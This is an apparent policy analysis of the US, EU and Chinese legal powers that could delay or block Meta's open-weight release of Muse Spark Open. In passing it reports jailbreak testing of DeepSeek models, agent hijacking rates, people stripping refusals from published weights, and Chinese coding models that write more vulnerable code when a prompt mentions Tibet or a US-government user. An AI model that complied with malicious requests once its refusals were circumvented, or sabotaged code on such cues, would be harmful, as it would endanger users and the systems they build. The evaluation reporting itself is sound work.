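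Three news organisations reported the same decision, so it is quite likely that officials did announce an exemption. Its limits are much less certain, because the White House had not published the framework and might never do so. Bloomberg emphasises Chinese models, while Reuters describes the exemption as covering open-weight models in general and gives Meta's Llama as an example of one. The broader version matters more here, since it would let Meta publish a model without the government even inviting the company to submit it for testing first.

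No official publicly explained the exemption, but Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave some idea of the administration's thinking at a conference in Las Vegas. He said the government wanted to support American open-source AI. He also said that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours of approval. The second point is an argument against compulsory rules for any model, and it doesn't explain why a voluntary test should cover closed models but not open ones.

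There are better reasons for the distinction. Dahlkamp and colleagues say the framework is aimed at the top products of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and note that open models did not yet match them. If the government can test only a few models carefully, it makes sense to start with the most capable. Chinese developers also had little reason to volunteer. Officials can also download and test any open model once it is out, as the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Using common tricks to get around refusals, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models (Manhattan Institute).

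However, if the government tests an open model only after release, it can no longer contain any danger it finds. Open models are also catching up with closed ones. The Manhattan Institute cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best Chinese open models trail the closed frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. With that lag, a dangerous hacking skill that officials first saw in a closed model in August would turn up in an untested open one between December and March.

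The exemption went against Dario Amodei's call for mandatory tests of both open and closed models. On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators also asked Trump to work with Congress on a permanent testing law for the most advanced American models. They complained about "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" while Chinese alternatives looked cheaper and more predictable. The administration and the senators both worried about losing customers to China, but the senators thought a published law would be less burdensome than unwritten rules.

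For Meta, the exemption removed a possible delay before a release. It did not protect the company from an export-control letter, and because the policy is unpublished, the administration can drop it without public notice.

### A federal power to suspend a release

The most detailed federal proposal that would let the government block releases is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced on 23 July 2026. Under its emergency provision, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deployment to include making a model available for copying and modification, so publishing weights is covered. Releasing the weights of a previously closed model can count as a "substantial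 modification", which would require a new public report on its risks.

The largest developers would also have to hire a private verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, with continuous access to their unpublished test results. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the verifier must alert the Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. This fixes the weakness in SB 1047 because someone outside the company could see the evidence while the weights were still private.

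The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which lasts 45 days, and then a final order, which lasts 90. If one followed directly after the other, Meta would have to wait

45 + 90 = 135 days,

and the Secretary could renew the final order by making a fresh finding. Meta would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close for that. It could demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and breaking it wilfully would be a crime. The procedure is much fairer than the one Anthropic got in June, and would probably be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge.

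It would also partly replace that earlier procedure, because the emergency power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could presumably still send an export-control letter for another reason, such as the risk that a foreign military would use the model.

The bill has two gaps that could let an open release through. First, it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so Muse Spark Open might not be covered. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise its threshold every year in either direction. Second, the bill defines "imminent" as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious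 injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Criminals might take months to use published weights. Meta would therefore argue that no attack is impending, while Commerce would say that the risk is impending as soon as Meta is about to publish.

Senators were discussing a similar power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Companies could challenge decisions in federal court. These terms come from four unnamed people, including two Senate aides and a lobbyist. Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed only that they were in talks, and the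 negotiators had not published a text by mid-September. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to fall under the bill. If the final version kept that threshold, Meta could be exempt.

A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, and would require them to build the means to do so (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)). The bill would not affect Meta's open-weight releases if this duty covered only copies the developer controls, as SB 1047's rightly did. If it covered every copy, no company could publish weights and obey the law.

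### Bans on hosting and business use

In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* reported that the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models. The Straits Times also mentioned officials who had considered restrictions. Neither article gives the text of a proposal.

The most likely restriction would be a rule against hosting unapproved models or using them in business. It would be easy to enforce against large cloud companies but nearly impossible to enforce against someone running a model on four Mac Studios at home. If the rule excluded only Chinese models, it would remove Meta's strongest open competitors from the American market and give Meta more reason to publish. If every open model needed approval, Meta could still post its weights, but it couldn't collect fees from American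 hosting companies until the government agreed. For a company that wants those fees, the rule would work much like a licence to publish.

Such a ban would be costly for American businesses. A House report released in November found Chinese open models "widely used" across the economy (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). In August, 60% of the tokens that Americans sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. The report raised security concerns about the Chinese models, but Uren found these vague and thought the report's best recommendation was to build up an American alternative. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing their lower costs (Dille,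 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Proposals to encourage open releases

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would make it government policy to help American open models succeed. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced it on 27 August 2026, and a House subcommittee approved it five days later. His office's announcement, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), says the bill would direct the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to adopting American open models. The department would also have to assess the security risks of models from foreign adversaries, including whether they could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

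The announcement mentions no equivalent assessment for American models, which is strange because a terrorist seeking help with a virus could use a model from any country. The bill would give Meta some political support but no new right to publish, and it wouldn't stop Commerce or a court from acting against a release. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, lists it as still in committee, and there is no sign of a later vote.

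Leading AI companies want Congress to exempt them from some antitrust rules so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that companies using the exemption be required in return to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The Institute hopes this would win back users from Chinese models. It counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen, 2.6 times the number derived from all of Meta's models.

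This would produce more open releases and also let an outside evaluator hold back a dangerous one. Neither the Evans bill nor the FRONTIER Act does both. But it would probably appeal least to Meta, which already publishes some of its models and has defended distillation. It suits Anthropic or OpenAI better, though they might decide that cooperating against distillation isn't worth releasing their weights. Congress would also have to stop competitors from using the exemption to agree to release only weak models. No known bill has adopted the idea.

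### After the November elections

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in the House. His plans include independently verified safety standards and fines for companies that violate them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

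Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules for frontier developers. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier draft by the same two sponsors that would have suspended state laws for three years. Trahan's new outline would let stricter state laws stand and override only weaker ones. Even the original FRONTIER Act might have spared a state ban on dangerous releases like the one in SB 1047, because such a ban is not a transparency, audit or reporting rule. A court could still have found that the ban conflicted with the federal emergency power.

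The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November that some House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill, co-written by Obernolte, before they lost their majority on 3 January. As of 2 December, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

The new majority could hold a House vote on a mandatory test or a power to block releases, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans there would have to agree. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, that would mean 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump's view may therefore decide whether Congress can stop Meta from publishing a model before his term ends in January 2029.

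## The EU AI Act and Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice

The European Union's AI Act could interfere with an open release. It covers any company that supplies AI models to the European market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to question developers, test their models and demand that they restrict or withdraw one. But the Act doesn't require Meta to get permission before it publishes weights, and the Commission's strongest measures lose most of their effect once the weights are public.

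### How a model becomes a systemic-risk model

The Act has basic rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes about that many operations, and all of Meta's main language models are well above the threshold.

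The Act sets stricter rules for models with systemic risk, which is a risk specific to the most capable models, those that could affect the whole EU market through their reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the Commission's online copy of Article 51, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the criteria for designation, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data.

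Llama 3.1, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, was almost four times over the threshold in 2024. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights per token, so it would cross the line after

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 40 trillion tokens,

roughly two and a half times what Llama 3.1 was trained on. Meta's announcement doesn't give the number, but 40 trillion is plausible for a 2026 model, and reinforcement learning adds to the total. The model therefore probably exceeds the European threshold, even if it falls short of the American one, which is ten times higher.

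A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can argue in the same notification that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones and so belongs outside the class. Meta would have had some evidence for this, since Alexandr Wang had said that the first Muse Spark was not in the top tier, and Lambert ranked the open version behind two Chinese models. As with the marginal-risk test, the baseline moves, so a company that waits six months to publish a model has a better argument than it had at the start. But if the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so Meta couldn't use the dispute to postpone them.

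### What open-source models escape

Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements.

| Duty | Free and open-source, no systemic risk | Other licence, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, any licence |
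|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) points out that the Act doesn't define "open-source", which leaves the Commission some room for interpretation. The Commission has interpreted the term to exclude models that the developer monetises, and Constantin adds that a licence with a user threshold doesn't qualify either. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence should qualify. Muse Spark Open's licence probably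 doesn't because of its hosting clause, and the old Llama licences had the same problem with their user limit.

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk because openness solves only some of the problems the Act addresses. The Commission justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that open models are transparent by nature. A company that can download and test a model has less need for the developer's documentation. But access to the weights doesn't make a model less useful to an attacker, and may make it more useful.

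Losing the exemption gives Meta no reason to keep a model closed, since a closed model has the same duties. Only the Act's safety duties might give it a reason, because they are harder to meet when anyone can modify the model.

### The safety duties after release

A developer of a systemic-risk model must first evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it do harm. Evaluation works much the same for open and closed models as long as it happens before release. A serious test of an open model would include fine-tuning it, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did.

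The developer must also assess and reduce risks from the model's development, release and use, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. "Use" presumably includes foreseeable misuse by people who have downloaded the weights. Meta can respond fully to a bad assessment only before release, while it can still change the model or keep it closed.

Someone who modifies a model rarely takes over these duties. The Commission generally treats a modifier as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with exactly 10²⁵ operations, that is

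10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

about 280,000 times as much as the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. A person who strips out the refusals and reposts the model would therefore have none of the Act's duties for model providers. This spares thousands of small developers a heavy burden, but it leaves nobody with a duty to assess the version that is most likely to cause trouble.

Open release weakens incident reporting most. Developers must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, according to a headline linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI could do that because it was running the models, but Meta might never hear of an attack carried out with a private copy of Muse Spark Open.

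The cybersecurity duty covers the model and the machines that hold it, partly to prevent theft. Once Meta publishes the weights, nobody needs to steal them, so weights need protection under the code of practice only until the developer publishes or securely deletes them. The duty still matters before release, because a thief could otherwise publish the model before Meta had finished testing it.

### Why Meta refused to sign

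The code of practice is a voluntary guide to how developers can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of systemic-risk models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, as the news site Arab48 notes.

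Eight days after the code of practice was published, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign it. He said that Europe was on the wrong path on AI, and that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. He also predicted that it would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on it.

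Kaplan's objection about scope has some basis, because the Act requires developers to evaluate their models but doesn't require outside evaluators, whereas the code expects independent evaluators in many cases. The Commission asked about independent external evaluations in its first questions to developers under its new powers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But the objection is harder for Meta to make now, because Mark Zuckerberg called independent evaluators best practice in September 2026.

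Refusing to sign didn't release Meta from any legal duty. A developer outside the code must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means", and the Commission decides whether those are good enough. Meta could offer its own safety framework as part of its evidence, but the framework might not cover every risk the Commission has in mind. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists nuclear and radiological incidents, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that the Commission expects the most advanced developers to address. Meta's April 2026 framework covered cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

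In the first year, the AI Office offered to work closely with signatories so that their models could reach the market without delay, and promised to assume good faith if they hadn't yet carried out every commitment. Meta seems to have managed without this help. In its training data summary, Meta (2026) reports that it placed the closed model Muse Spark on the EU market on 8 April 2026, the same day as the American launch.

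That grace period ended on 2 August 2026, and the main advantage of signing now is having less to explain. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in Europe, says the office expects providers either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Commission is judging every provider against a voluntary code, which gives Kaplan's complaint some merit. Meta can still propose other methods, but it has to persuade the Commission that they work equally well.

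### What the Commission can now demand

The Commission can start by asking for documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. Under Article 91, the developer must answer, and the Commission can fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access through an API or by other means, including source code. Anyone can test published weights, so this power is most useful while the developer still holds the only copies.

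The last step is Article 93, which lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with the basic duties;
- steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses its request. The article requires a restriction to be necessary and appropriate, but doesn't explicitly require an evaluation first. In an emergency, the Commission might therefore request a restriction based on documents alone.

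A less confrontational way to change a release is through commitments that a developer offers during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter. For example, Meta might promise to give European security teams a model two months before publishing its weights. Such a promise would be easier to enforce than one in Meta's own framework, which the company can rewrite.

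It is less certain that the Commission can use these powers before a model is on the market, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) and TechCentral.ie both report that it can evaluate models before release. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development "before they are placed on the market", so Meta could argue that an unreleased model falls outside the Commission's powers. The Commission would reply that the Act requires developers to give notice as soon as they know a model will cross the threshold, which would be odd if the law ignored models in development. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has also said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

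Meta's new practice of selling access to a model before releasing its weights weakens its side of this argument. The closed Muse Spark had been on the EU market for six months when Meta published the weights of a later version. If the two versions count as one model, the Commission could have evaluated it in the summer and asked Meta to offer it only through an API. Regulators don't have that opportunity when a company publishes weights on launch day.

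### The largest possible fine

Stan gives the ceiling for fines as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum matters only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, so the maximum would be

0.03 × $201 billion ≈ $6.0 billion.

Meta will spend that much on data centres and equipment in about two and a half weeks of 2026, even at the low end of its forecast. But that amount is 6,000 times the largest fine for a single violation of California's SB 53, and almost certainly more than Meta could earn by licensing one open model to hosting companies.

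The Commission would probably fine Meta much less than the maximum. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, then about $16 billion for Meta. An incomplete document would hardly justify a fine of billions under the AI Act, though openly defying a demand to withdraw a dangerous model might.

### Recalls and excluded users

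A demand to restrict a model could work if it came before the weights were public. Meta could keep offering the model through an API, and European regulators could monitor how people used it. A recall after release would be much weaker, because Meta can't retrieve copies people already have. Article 93 also covers only the developer, so the Commission would need another legal basis to act against other people who kept sharing the files.

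Meta can also try to avoid the Act by leaving Europeans out of the licence. It left them out for Llama 3.2's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and for Llama 4. The terms gave no rights to people living in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there, except as end users of products that contained the models. Meta blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation, though the dispute in 2024 was mostly about privacy law and training on Europeans' data. The AI Act's duties for models didn't begin until August 2025.

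Excluding the EU may work in law if the exclusion is clear enough. The Act applies to a model that its developer places on the EU market, and the Commission counts a download as one way of doing that. In the Commission's view, if a developer unequivocally rules out distribution and use in the EU, a company that still builds the model into a product for Europe becomes responsible as the model's provider. Llama's exception for end users weakens this defence, because it allowed foreign companies to bring the models into Europe inside their products.

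In practice, a clause like this will deter legitimate users, such as a German hospital whose lawyers will choose another model, but not criminals, who will download the files from an American site. Europe would then face most of the danger of an open release and get few of the benefits. Meta could also lose European customers to Mistral, whose trillion-parameter Large 4 is also an open-weight model. The U.S. Commerce Department might even argue that weights closed to a whole continent are not available "without restrictions" and so remain under export control.

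A company determined to publish would lose less by excluding Europe than by cancelling the release. The Commission therefore has more influence over whether Europeans can get a model lawfully than over whether its weights are public. The threat of a fine could prevent a worldwide release only if Meta considered the European market too valuable to leave out.

### Muse Spark Open in Europe

Meta seems to have included Europe this time. Neither its announcement nor the published accounts of the licence mention any excluded countries. Meta also lists Nebius, a Dutch company in which it has invested heavily, among those offering the model through an API.

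Neither Meta nor the Commission has publicly said whether Muse Spark Open is a systemic-risk model. TechCentral.ie discussed the release in relation to the Act but reported no classification. The estimate of the model's training computation suggests that the presumption applies, but Meta may have contested it privately.

Meta has complied with at least part of the Act. The training summary for the closed model Muse Spark names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the provider, so the Commission has a company inside the EU to deal with. AIAL, a research group that grades these summaries, gave this one overall scores of about 72 out of 100 for transparency and 48 for usefulness in its *Muse Spark* (2026).

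The AI Office used its new powers for the first time in late August, when it sent questions to AI companies. Mätzler's date of Monday 24 August is more likely than Mondaq's date of 29 August, which was a Saturday. One set of questions covered safety, security and the monitoring of models already on the market. Virkkunen confirmed that it went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models, but didn't name them. Another set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor taken part in informal talks. Meta had published a training summary for Muse Spark by July, so it was perhaps more likely to receive the safety questions than the copyright ones.

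In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Arab48 stressed that a request is not a finding of wrongdoing. By early December there was no public record of a formal case, a demand under Article 93 or a fine against Meta over Muse Spark Open. The Commission knew about the release in advance, because Meta had promised it eight days after the new powers took effect. Any objection the Commission made in the two months that followed was private and did not stop the release.

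## China's draft export controls on large models

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls that would give it some power over Chinese companies' releases of model weights. American and European orders could not stop those releases, so many people conclude that restraining Meta would be futile because a Chinese developer would soon release something just as capable. That argument now depends partly on what the Chinese government decides.

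### The draft catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, and a longer list of those they may export only under restrictions. (CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the 2025 version.) On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment.

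The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six prohibited AI technologies and 17 restricted ones. The prohibited group includes AI that writes and mutates malicious code, agents built for defence or critical infrastructure, and models trained on "core data", the category the state treats as most sensitive. The restricted group includes AI that helps find software vulnerabilities and models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or social stability. The restriction on important data does not apply to a model if such data make up no more than 0.1% of its training data and it meets several other conditions, or if the data were lawfully public.

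For an ordinary flagship model, the entry that matters is the one on the "core technology" of large models. It applies to a model that reaches any of these thresholds:

- at least 10²⁶ training operations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a "global leading" level of capability, which means a place in the world's top ten.

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training or running the model faster.

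Press reports disagree about how the conditions combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes restrictions on models that are trained on important data and also pass the size or ranking test. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the data rule as a separate entry and the three thresholds as alternatives. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a close reading of the draft, also concludes that any one threshold is enough. That reading is probably right, and it would cover a model with 2 trillion parameters even if its developer trained it entirely on public data.

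It is unclear whether the ministries have finished the catalogue since the consultation closed or, if not, when they will. In an earlier revision, comments closed on 28 January 2023, according to the official notice carried by Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department, and the final text appeared almost 11 months later, on 21 December. The same interval would put the new catalogue in early October 2027. In the earlier revision, the ministries proposed seven new entries and ended up with four. They also narrowed some entries on advanced technology after hearing from industry, according to *因时而变* by the law firm Han Kun (2024). But that revision was meant to shorten the catalogue, so it is an imperfect guide to one that lengthens it.

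### Which models the thresholds catch

Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, has more than 2 trillion parameters, which puts it above the size threshold. ChinaTalk cites data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models and their training, showing only three other Chinese models above the threshold: ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai had none, but all three had models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and their next releases may well exceed the threshold. Muse Spark Open, which was not made by a Chinese company, has 816 billion parameters, less than half the threshold.

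The threshold for training operations currently catches nobody in China. Epoch's estimates put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, so they tend to build very large models that use only a small part of their weights for each token. The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B appears to mean 2.4 trillion weights in total and 95 billion in use at a time. To reach the threshold, Alibaba would have had to train it on

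10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 × 10⁹) ≈ 175 trillion tokens,

more than eleven times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. A rule based on total size catches this kind of model much sooner. It is also easier to evade, since a developer can choose to stop at 1.9 trillion.

The top-ten test could cover many more models. It counts rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large platforms for overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or usage, and the draft names no official ranking. A cheap, popular model could therefore qualify on usage alone. By April 2026, Chinese laboratories were handling more than 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, according to the Manhattan Institute, so several of their models might make the top ten for usage. GLM-5.3 could be covered this way even though it is too small for the size threshold.

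### When publication counts as an export

The American order against Anthropic treated access to a model's answers as an export. The Chinese draft would leave such access alone and control the movement of the model itself. The Commerce Ministry explained this in answers to reporters, which the technology site ITHome reproduced in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). For a model in the restricted group, the results are as follows:

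| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells answers through an API, an app or a website | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on people's own devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run | An export that needs a licence |
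| Publishes the weights as open source | An export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| Leaves already published weights online | Outside the controls |

The ministry promised that companies would receive automatic licences more or less as soon as they applied. But they would have to apply before publishing, when the government can still prevent the release. A Chinese company would have a harder time than Meta arguing that publication frees the weights from control, because the draft requires a licence to publish them.

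Companies must already register exports of the 40 technologies before making them. This duty took effect on 16 October and covers exports they had started but not finished. Registration is not a request for permission. The duty applies, among other cases, when a company licenses domestic technology for use abroad, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give model weights as an example. It isn't certain that posting weights publicly counts. ChinaTalk points to a question on the form about exports made without a contract, which may be intended for open releases. But etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports that the ministry also asks for the recipient, destination and expected value, and a developer that posts free weights on Hugging Face has no sensible answer to any of these.

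### Is Beijing closing its models?

There is some evidence that Chinese officials have considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In July 2026, World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流* relayed a Reuters report, based on three unnamed people, that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss such limits. The discussion included some open-weight models and ones not yet released. The officials apparently feared that the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos to find flaws in Chinese software.

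The thresholds would also cover more models over time if they stayed fixed. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The ministries have promised to remove outdated technologies from the list, which might mean raising the thresholds, but they haven't said how often.

Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found it unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice, and thought the paperwork alone could delay or prevent Chinese companies' partnerships with global cloud providers (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). This is a real risk for a company that wants to give Amazon the weights before launch, but a smaller one if Amazon downloads them after release, because published weights fall outside the controls.

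Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of open models but "is making clear that it can". *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, takes much the same view but is more approving. It argues that China now has technologies that other countries want, and that the controls give it something to bargain with. The state-run Global Times calls the revision routine in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, but the ministries have never before made companies register exports while a draft was still open for comment.

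The draft fits Thorbecke's reading better. It offers open releases automatic licences and exempts everything companies publish before the rules become final, which a government that wanted to end open releases would hardly do. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives developers a reason to hurry. Beijing has also used the catalogue as a reserve power before. In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a say in any sale.

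In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new catalogue, the Commerce Ministry could require an export licence for a similar purchase.

### American and Chinese open models

From February 2025 to February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. Among open releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models had a very permissive licence (Apache 2.0 or MIT), compared with 29% of the American ones. These figures come from the Manhattan Institute, which adds that some of the largest American open releases in 2026 were built on Chinese models.

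Lambert still ranks Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 above Meta's Muse Spark Open, but Muse Spark Open is probably easier to run than Kimi K3. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.4 trillion weights take up 1.2 TB, about three times as much as Muse Spark Open. Someone with limited hardware might therefore get more out of Meta's model even though it scores lower.

For an American hospital or government agency, a Chinese model may be a poor substitute. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned a topic such as Tibet. Booz Allen, a consulting firm, found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told the user worked for the US government. In CAISI's tests, agents built on DeepSeek's models were, on average, 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on two leading American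 closed models. Open weights don't seem to be the cause, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model CAISI tested.

Most of this matters much less to a criminal. An attacker needs a model that can write an exploit and won't refuse, and may not care how it answers questions about Tibet. So when an equally capable Chinese model is already public, blocking Meta's model would take away more from legitimate users than from attackers.

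The gap between open and closed models is harder to measure because it depends on the task. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the best Chinese open models are four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, which suggests that the gap there has narrowed by roughly a third since 2025. This is weak evidence about biology, where a model could be much further ahead or behind.

Part of the speed may come from imitating American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, and in September 2026 American security agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms. China's Commerce Ministry rejected American plans for investigations and sanctions over distillation, and accused the United States of acting on "fabricated grounds" (MOFCOM). If Kratsios is right, Chinese releases depend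 partly on what American companies make available. Better protection against distillation might lengthen the gap, and publishing a new American frontier model would shorten it for everyone.

### When somebody else would release it anyway

The argument that blocking a release is futile is strong if an equal or better model is already public. It would have applied to Muse Spark Open in October, because anyone who wanted a capable model without an American company monitoring their use could already have used Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. An order against Meta would not have made either unavailable. The regulator would still have to check the specific danger, since a model that ranks third overall might rank first at virology. Without evidence of such a lead, the release probably added little risk.

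The argument is much weaker if Meta would be the first to release weights at a new level of capability. Suppose Muse Wonder were better at breaking into networks than any open model. A Chinese company might be expected to release an equally capable model, but that is a forecast, and even if it proved right, the release would come later. If the estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag holds and Wonder is level with the closed frontier, keeping its weights private would delay the public availability of that skill by the same period.

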